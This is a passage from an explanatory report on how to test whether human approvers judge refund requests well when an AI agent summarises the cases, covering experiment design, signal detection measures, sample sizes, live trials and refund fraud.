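The main objection to this format is that an approver who sees one paragraph on each side may conclude that the request is a close call. A capable model can find some argument for almost any refund, and some argument against a refund that the customer is plainly owed.

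There is some evidence that people who judge two AI arguments are easy to mislead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people read debates between AI models about short mysteries and decided which side was right. Some of them explained their decisions, and 196 of these explanations were about debates where one side used a biased argument. In 121 of the 196 (62%), the judge had sided with the biased debater.

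Checkable evidence helped in at least one of the mysteries, which was about a diamond necklace. Judges who based their decision on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, compared with 4 of 16 for the others. The groups were small, and the advantage was less clear across all the stories. On a refund screen, the equivalent would be a delivery scan or a quoted message.

Splitting up the advice may also make approvers more or less generous without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of breaking down an AI system's advice, which was right 75% of the time. The format changed how often people followed the advice but didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong.

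The format could do harm overall even if it helps with difficult requests. Suppose that 80 of every 100 requests have a clear answer and 20 are close calls.

| | Correct on the 80 clear requests | Correct on the 20 close requests | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neutral summary for all | 76 (95%) | 12 (60%) | 88 |
| For and against for all | 68 (85%) | 15 (75%) | 83 |
| For and against for close requests only | 76 (95%) | 15 (75%) | 91 |

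If the two arguments create doubt about clear requests, the company loses more on those requests than it gains on the close ones. It should therefore use the format only where software finds a real question, such as a disputed date in a request made outside the return window. The coffee machine request would qualify, unlike a parcel returned on time.

The prompts can reduce the risk further by requiring each point to cite a message or a record and by allowing the two sides to differ in length. A model that finds no support for its side should write "no supported argument". As on the approval screen, a contradiction should appear directly below the statement it conflicts with, so message 17 would move up under message 3.

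The format also limits the decision to a refund or no refund, although the right answer for the coffee machine is a repair. Neither advocate has a reason to suggest a repair, so the person deciding has to learn of that option from the facts that software supplies and from a "repair under warranty" button on the screen.

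## Measuring the effect on approvals

A company has to test its own approvers to learn whether a neutral summary, a full list of fields and a screen that puts message 17 directly below message 3 improve their decisions. Paired transcripts test only the agent, and no published experiment appears to have measured how an AI agent's case summaries affect refund approvals.

### Settling which requests were warranted

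The experiment uses closed cases, so it doesn't affect any customer. Reviewers first use the full file (the whole chat, system records, any attachments and the policy) to decide which requests were warranted. The original approvals can't be used as the correct answers, because they came from the process the company wants to test.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the amount should have been lower. Three law students independently checked each case against written guidelines, and the majority decided. They spent about 14 minutes on a case, while the court's own staff average four.

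A company should check how often its reviewers agree before it counts their votes. Raw agreement can be misleading. On one requirement in the court audit, pairs of students agreed in 92% of cases, but most cases met the requirement, so they would have agreed about 84% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84) = 0.5

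A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The audit's kappas ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, and the researchers added the third student to get more reliable answers. If people with the full file can't agree on a refund, the policy is probably unclear, and the company should leave that case out of the experiment.

The sample should also include refused requests. The court audit covered only judgments the court had granted, so it could not identify any the court had wrongly refused.

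### Eight versions of each case

The company then prepares every case in eight versions, which combine three choices.

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the summary | Neutral | Sympathetic |
| Context | Complete | One fact missing |
| Recommended decision | Shown | Hidden |

Software randomly picks one of the eight summary versions for each approver and case, and no approver sees the same case twice. In this design, called a factorial experiment, every decision counts towards all three comparisons. For example, of 800 decisions, about 400 follow a neutrally worded summary and 400 a sympathetic one, and the same 800 can also be divided by whether the summary was complete.

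For the coffee machine, the missing fact would be the one in message 17. In a case where the concession is warranted, the missing fact should be one that helps the customer, such as a complaint they sent in the first week. Otherwise the experiment would cover only omissions that work in the customer's favour. The experiment should use the agent's actual recommendations, including the wrong ones.

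For each decision, the software records:

- whether the approver accepted the request, which gives the warranted and unwarranted approval rates;
- the amount approved;
- the time taken;
- which messages and records the approver opened.

The amount matters because some decisions aren't a plain yes or no, such as offering the coffee machine customer a $100 credit. The company should decide in advance whether that counts as an approval. It should also report the average amount paid beyond what the full file supports. For this customer, the excess is the full $100. The record of what approvers opened can help explain a result. If they open the chat less often after reading a sympathetic summary, the wording may be discouraging them from checking.

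In the court study's experiment, 66 law students had ten minutes per case, and the software marked any requirement they hadn't finished as satisfied. The same rule in a refund experiment would count decisions that ran out of time as approvals. It is better to record those decisions separately and to give approvers about as much time as they have on an ordinary day.

The company can also ask approvers how confident they are. Hossain and colleagues did this in their study of four approval screens and calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and whether the person was right. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score was 0.210 with the short description and 0.143 with the consequence screen.

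### When one change depends on another

Suppose that approvers in the experiment accept these shares of unwarranted requests. The figures are invented.

| | Complete summary | One fact missing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 20% | 35% |
| Sympathetic wording | 24% | 55% |

Sympathetic wording raises the approval rate by 4 percentage points when the summary is complete and by 20 when a fact is missing. The difference, 16 points, is the interaction, meaning how much the effect of wording depends on whether the summary is complete. The average effect of wording is 12 points, which is too high for complete summaries and too low for incomplete ones. This company should fix the missing facts first, because wording matters much less once the summary is complete.

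If the bottom right figure were 39%, sympathetic wording would add 4 points in both columns. There would be no interaction, so fixing one problem would not reduce the other.

The effect of showing the recommended decision could also depend on context. Hiding it might help approvers who have all the facts, but harm those who are missing one and have little else to base a decision on. The company should draw up the same table for warranted requests, since a change that protects it from bad refunds may also hurt customers with a good case.

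### Better judgement or just more refusals

Approvers can lower their unwarranted approval rate by getting better at telling warranted requests from unwarranted ones, or by refusing more requests of both kinds. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two effects. In this model, each request gives the approver an impression of how strong the case is. Warranted requests seem stronger on average, but the two groups overlap. The approver approves every request that seems stronger than some threshold.

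The ability to tell requests apart, called d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average impressions, measured in standard deviations. The lean towards approval or refusal, called c, is how far the threshold is from the midpoint between those averages.

d′ = z(warranted approval rate) − z(unwarranted approval rate)

c = −½ × [z(warranted approval rate) + z(unwarranted approval rate)]

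The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the approver can't tell the two kinds of request apart. A negative c means the approver leans towards accepting, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same convention for people who take advice from AI. Ben, who accepted 80% of both kinds of request, has a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.84.

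The four-screen study did not use these measures, but its totals are enough to calculate them. Each screen had 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests, which correspond to unwarranted and warranted ones.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 | 110 | 1.26 | −0.75 |
| Exact action details | 52 | 108 | 1.45 | −0.56 |
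| Full log in time order | 39 | 105 | 1.60 | −0.35 |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 | 103 | 1.77 | −0.19 |

From the first screen to the last, people got better at telling legitimate requests from unsafe ones and also became less inclined to approve. Looking only at unsafe approvals would hide the second change. If their ability to tell requests apart (d′) had stayed at 1.26 and only their inclination to approve (c) had moved to −0.19, they would have approved about 40 unsafe requests instead of the first screen's 66, but only 95 legitimate ones instead of 110. Extra strictness could therefore explain most of the fall in unsafe approvals, but without better judgement, people would have approved fewer legitimate requests than they actually did on the last screen.

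The change in c is also more certain than the change in d′. By a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent, c rose by 0.57 (95% interval 0.3 to 0.8) and d′ rose by 0.52 (95% interval about 0 to 1.1). The study is good evidence that fuller screens made people stricter and weaker evidence that they made people more discerning, although comprehension scores also rose.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures in this field, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can't show whether a design has moved the threshold. A company can avoid this problem by reporting both approval rates, or d′ and c.

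Calculating d′ for a single approver needs a small correction, because an approver who accepts none of six unwarranted requests has a rate of 0%, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. None out of six then becomes 0.5 out of 7, or about 7%. The study also leaves "not sure" answers out of the calculation and reports them separately, which would also work for "ask the customer" responses.

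### How many approvers the experiment needs

Suppose a company wants to compare the last two screens and expects them to perform as they did in the study, with unwarranted approval rates of 32.5% and 24.2%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. On the normal curve, these choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84. For each screen, the company needs

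n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.325 × 0.675 + 0.242 × 0.758) / 0.0833² ≈ 455

unwarranted decisions, where 0.0833 is the difference between the two rates before rounding.

That figure assumes independent decisions, but some approvers are stricter than others, so decisions by the same person resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1 and each approver handles six unwarranted requests, the requirement grows by a factor of

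1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5

The company then needs about 683 decisions from 114 approvers for each screen. The four-screen study had 20 approvers per screen. Under the same assumptions, it had about a 22% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, so its uncertain result is no reason to reject the consequence screen.

Giving each approver more requests helps only up to a point. With 20 unwarranted requests each, the company needs 66 approvers per screen. With unlimited requests, it would still need about 46, because a small group may by chance include several strict people.

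Few companies have that many approvers. A smaller company can show each approver every version, as the eight-version experiment does, so that a strict approver affects both sides of each comparison. If a change affects all approvers about equally, the company needs decisions on roughly 410 unwarranted requests for each side. Twelve approvers could supply these by handling about 70 unwarranted requests each, half for each side. Cases also differ in difficulty, so the analysis should use a statistical model like that of Hossain and colleagues, which gave every participant and every scenario its own starting approval rate.

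Detecting an interaction of 8 points takes about four times as many decisions as detecting an average effect of 8 points, because the analysis has to compare four smaller groups. A study with twelve approvers can provide only weak evidence of an interaction.

Harm to customers with legitimate requests can be even harder to detect. Approvals of these requests differed by only 1.7 percentage points between the last two screens, and detecting a drop that small would take about 6,500 independent decisions on legitimate requests per screen. The company should therefore decide beforehand how large a drop it can tolerate, then check whether the results rule out a larger one. The four-screen study couldn't rule out a drop of 5 points, since its interval ran from a fall of 10.9 points to a rise of 7.5.

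### What the result is worth in a real queue

Half of the requests in the four-screen study were unwarranted, but a refund queue may have a far smaller share. The table applies the study's rates to 1,000 requests, of which 100 are unwarranted. It uses the invented costs from the discussion of recommendations, which are $240 for paying an unwarranted refund and $100 for refusing a warranted one.

| Screen | Unwarranted requests approved | Warranted requests refused | Total mistakes | Total cost |
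|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 | 75.0 | 130.0 | $20,700 |
| Exact action details | 43.3 | 90.0 | 133.3 | $19,400 |
| Full log in time order | 32.5 | 112.5 | 145.0 | $19,050 |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2 | 127.5 | 151.7 | $18,550 |

The consequence screen had the fewest mistakes in the study but has the most in this queue, because nine in ten requests here are warranted and even a small rise in wrong refusals affects many customers. It still costs the least, since an unwarranted refund costs more than a wrong refusal.

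Moving from the full log to the consequence screen prevents about 8 bad approvals and causes 15 more wrong refusals. If p is the share of requests that are unwarranted, the two numbers are equal when

p × 8.33 = (1 − p) × 1.67

which gives a p of about 17%. Below that, the consequence screen causes more mistakes than it prevents.

Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on the cost of each kind of error. In the queue with 100 unwarranted requests, the switch saves $2,000 in bad refunds and loses $1,500 through wrong refusals, a net gain of $500. In the same queue, it would lose money if each wrong refusal cost more than $133, perhaps because customers stopped buying from the shop. If only about 8% of requests were unwarranted, the switch would break even at the original costs.

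The costs also imply how far approvers should lean towards approval. In signal detection theory, the best threshold is

c = ln[(share unwarranted × cost of a bad approval) / (share warranted × cost of a wrong refusal)] / d′

For this queue and the consequence screen, that is ln[(0.1 × $240) / (0.9 × $100)] / 1.77, or about −0.75. If approvers had the d′ measured with that screen but were as inclined to approve as they are with the short description, they would accept 95% of warranted requests and 45% of unwarranted ones, at a total cost of about $15,300. If a new screen improves judgement but makes approvers too strict, the company may do better to keep the screen and train them to refuse less.

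All of this assumes that approval rates stay the same when unwarranted requests are rare, which is doubtful. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger then, and call for studies that vary the share of unwarranted requests. A company could give some approvers a realistic mix, but if 10% of requests were unwarranted, each approver would have to handle 60 to see six unwarranted ones.

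### Testing on live requests

Approvers may behave differently when the money is real and the queue is long, so a trial on live requests should follow the experiment on closed cases. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that would be a good template, run at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace. It tested an AI agent that handled some support chats while a person watched and could take over.

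Alibaba used employee numbers to randomly assign 302 support workers to supervise the agent and 345 to work without it. The data covered 680,676 chats from the 14 days before the launch and the 17 days after it. The researchers compared the change among workers with the agent to the change among workers without it, so that anything affecting both groups, such as a sale, would cancel out. They also allowed for the similarity between chats handled by the same worker, as in the sample size calculation above.

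In chats simple enough for the agent, average duration fell by about a sixth, but customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. In the remaining chats, which people handled entirely, workers with the agent received ratings 0.09 points higher than the comparison group, apparently because they had more attention to spare. A refund trial should likewise check every kind of request, because a new screen for exceptions may change how approvers treat routine refunds.

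Workers put in less effort when the AI agent handed them a frustrated customer. They showed less initiative and sent about nine messages after taking over, compared with ten when the agent had run into a technical problem. Ratings in the frustrated group were 0.93 points lower than in similar chats handled entirely by people, but that comparison was not randomized because the agent had picked out customers who were already unhappy. Approvers may also put less effort into an angry customer's request, which is another reason to record what they open.

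The trial measured duration, repeat contacts and ratings, but not refund amounts, approval decisions or the effect of case summaries. Neither its measures nor the handover measures that Intercom recommends can show whether a concession was warranted. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an earlier Alibaba trial with 5,940 new support workers. That trial is a useful model for assigning people at random, but it didn't test refund approvals either.

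A refund trial therefore needs an audit of live decisions by reviewers who see the full file but don't know which screen the approver used. The audit has to cover both refusals and approvals, and the company has to adjust the results for how many of each it checks.

| | Decisions | Audited | Unwarranted in the audit | Estimated unwarranted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 850 | 170 (1 in 5) | 10 | 50 |
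| Refused | 150 | 75 (1 in 2) | 25 | 50 |

The estimated unwarranted approval rate is 50 out of 100, or 50%. Dividing 10 by the 35 unwarranted requests in the audit would give 29%, which makes the approvers look much better than they are.

### Approvers who get used to the screen

Approvers might read a new screen carefully in the first week and skim it by the tenth. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with this kind of change. It proposes a staged design in which some people gain the tool partway through and others lose it. With three periods, the design needs at least six groups.

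| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New screen | New screen | New screen |
| B | Old screen | Old screen | Old screen |
| C | Old screen | New screen | New screen |
| D | Old screen | Old screen | New screen |
| E | New screen | Old screen | Old screen |
| F | New screen | New screen | Old screen |

Suppose that early in period 3, the unwarranted approval rate is 33% in group A, 40% in B, 25% in D and 45% in F. The immediate effect of the new screen is a fall of 15 percentage points, the difference between B and D. Getting used to the screen raises the rate by 8 points, the difference between D and A. The lasting benefit is therefore only 7 points, the difference between B and A. Group F, which has lost the screen, has a rate 5 points higher than B, which never had it. This suggests that approvers in F have come to depend on the screen.

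The screen could instead be chosen at random for each request, which needs fewer approvers, but Wang and Baiocchi show that the results can be wrong if people adapt. An approver who sees the new screen half the time may get used to it more slowly than one who sees it all day, and habits from one screen may carry over to the other. The experiment on closed cases has the same weakness, so it is better at measuring first reactions than lasting ones.

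The staged design can't measure lasting effects beyond its final period. Splitting 12 approvers into six groups would also leave only two in each. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that two groups, one that always has the tool and one that never does, may work better for trials with few people. Such a trial still measures the overall effect in each period, but it can't determine how much of that effect comes from habit.

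### Approvers who talk to each other

The staged design also assumes that one approver's decisions don't depend on which screen a colleague has. In a shared office, an approver with the new screen may tell a colleague who has the old screen to look for contradictions late in the chat. The group with the old screen then improves too, and the trial underestimates the benefit.

Alibaba's workers were less likely to influence each other because they were remote and handled chats individually. The court study put its two groups in separate rooms. A company can assign whole teams or sites to a screen, but it then needs more teams. If each team makes 300 unwarranted decisions and the correlation between decisions in the same team is 0.02, detecting the difference between the last two screens takes about 11 teams per group. A company with only two teams can't separate the effect of the screen from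 the difference between the teams.

### Customers who change their approach

Customers in closed cases wrote their messages before the new approval step existed, so testing more approvers on these cases can't show how customers would change what they write. Once customers learn that a leak in the first week justifies an exception, more of them may report one.

Some customers will have professional help. Sun, Oest and colleagues (2021), in *Having Your Cake and Eating It*, studied services on underground forums that defraud online shops by manipulating staff and exploiting loopholes in company procedures. They found the scam is easy to scale and can get past traditional anti-fraud measures.

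AI has made evidence easier to fake. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people who had worked for merchants or shopping platforms in China. The interviewees described fabricated images of defects and said some merchants had responded by asking for videos from several angles, which customers often refused to send. On some platforms, certain keywords in a customer's messages can also cause the system to intervene and approve the refund. Interviews can't establish how common this fraud is, but they show why photos that were good evidence in last year's cases may be weak evidence now.

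Customers can share new tactics even when approvers are randomly assigned to screens. They don't know which screen their approver has, so a tactic can reach both groups. The comparison between screens may still be fair, but the share of unwarranted requests and the difficulty of spotting them can change in both groups. The company should therefore keep auditing a random sample after the rollout, add recent cases to its experiment and recalculate the costs with the current share of unwarranted requests.

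Customers can also try again after a refusal and reach an approver with the other screen. If the first approver refuses the $240 and the second approves it, a count by request shows one correct decision and one mistake, but the shop has still lost $240. Repeat requests could easily distort the results: after 43% of chats at Taobao, customers contacted support again about the same problem within seven days. The trial should link repeat requests about the same order, assign them to the same screen where possible, and report the final amount paid for each dispute.
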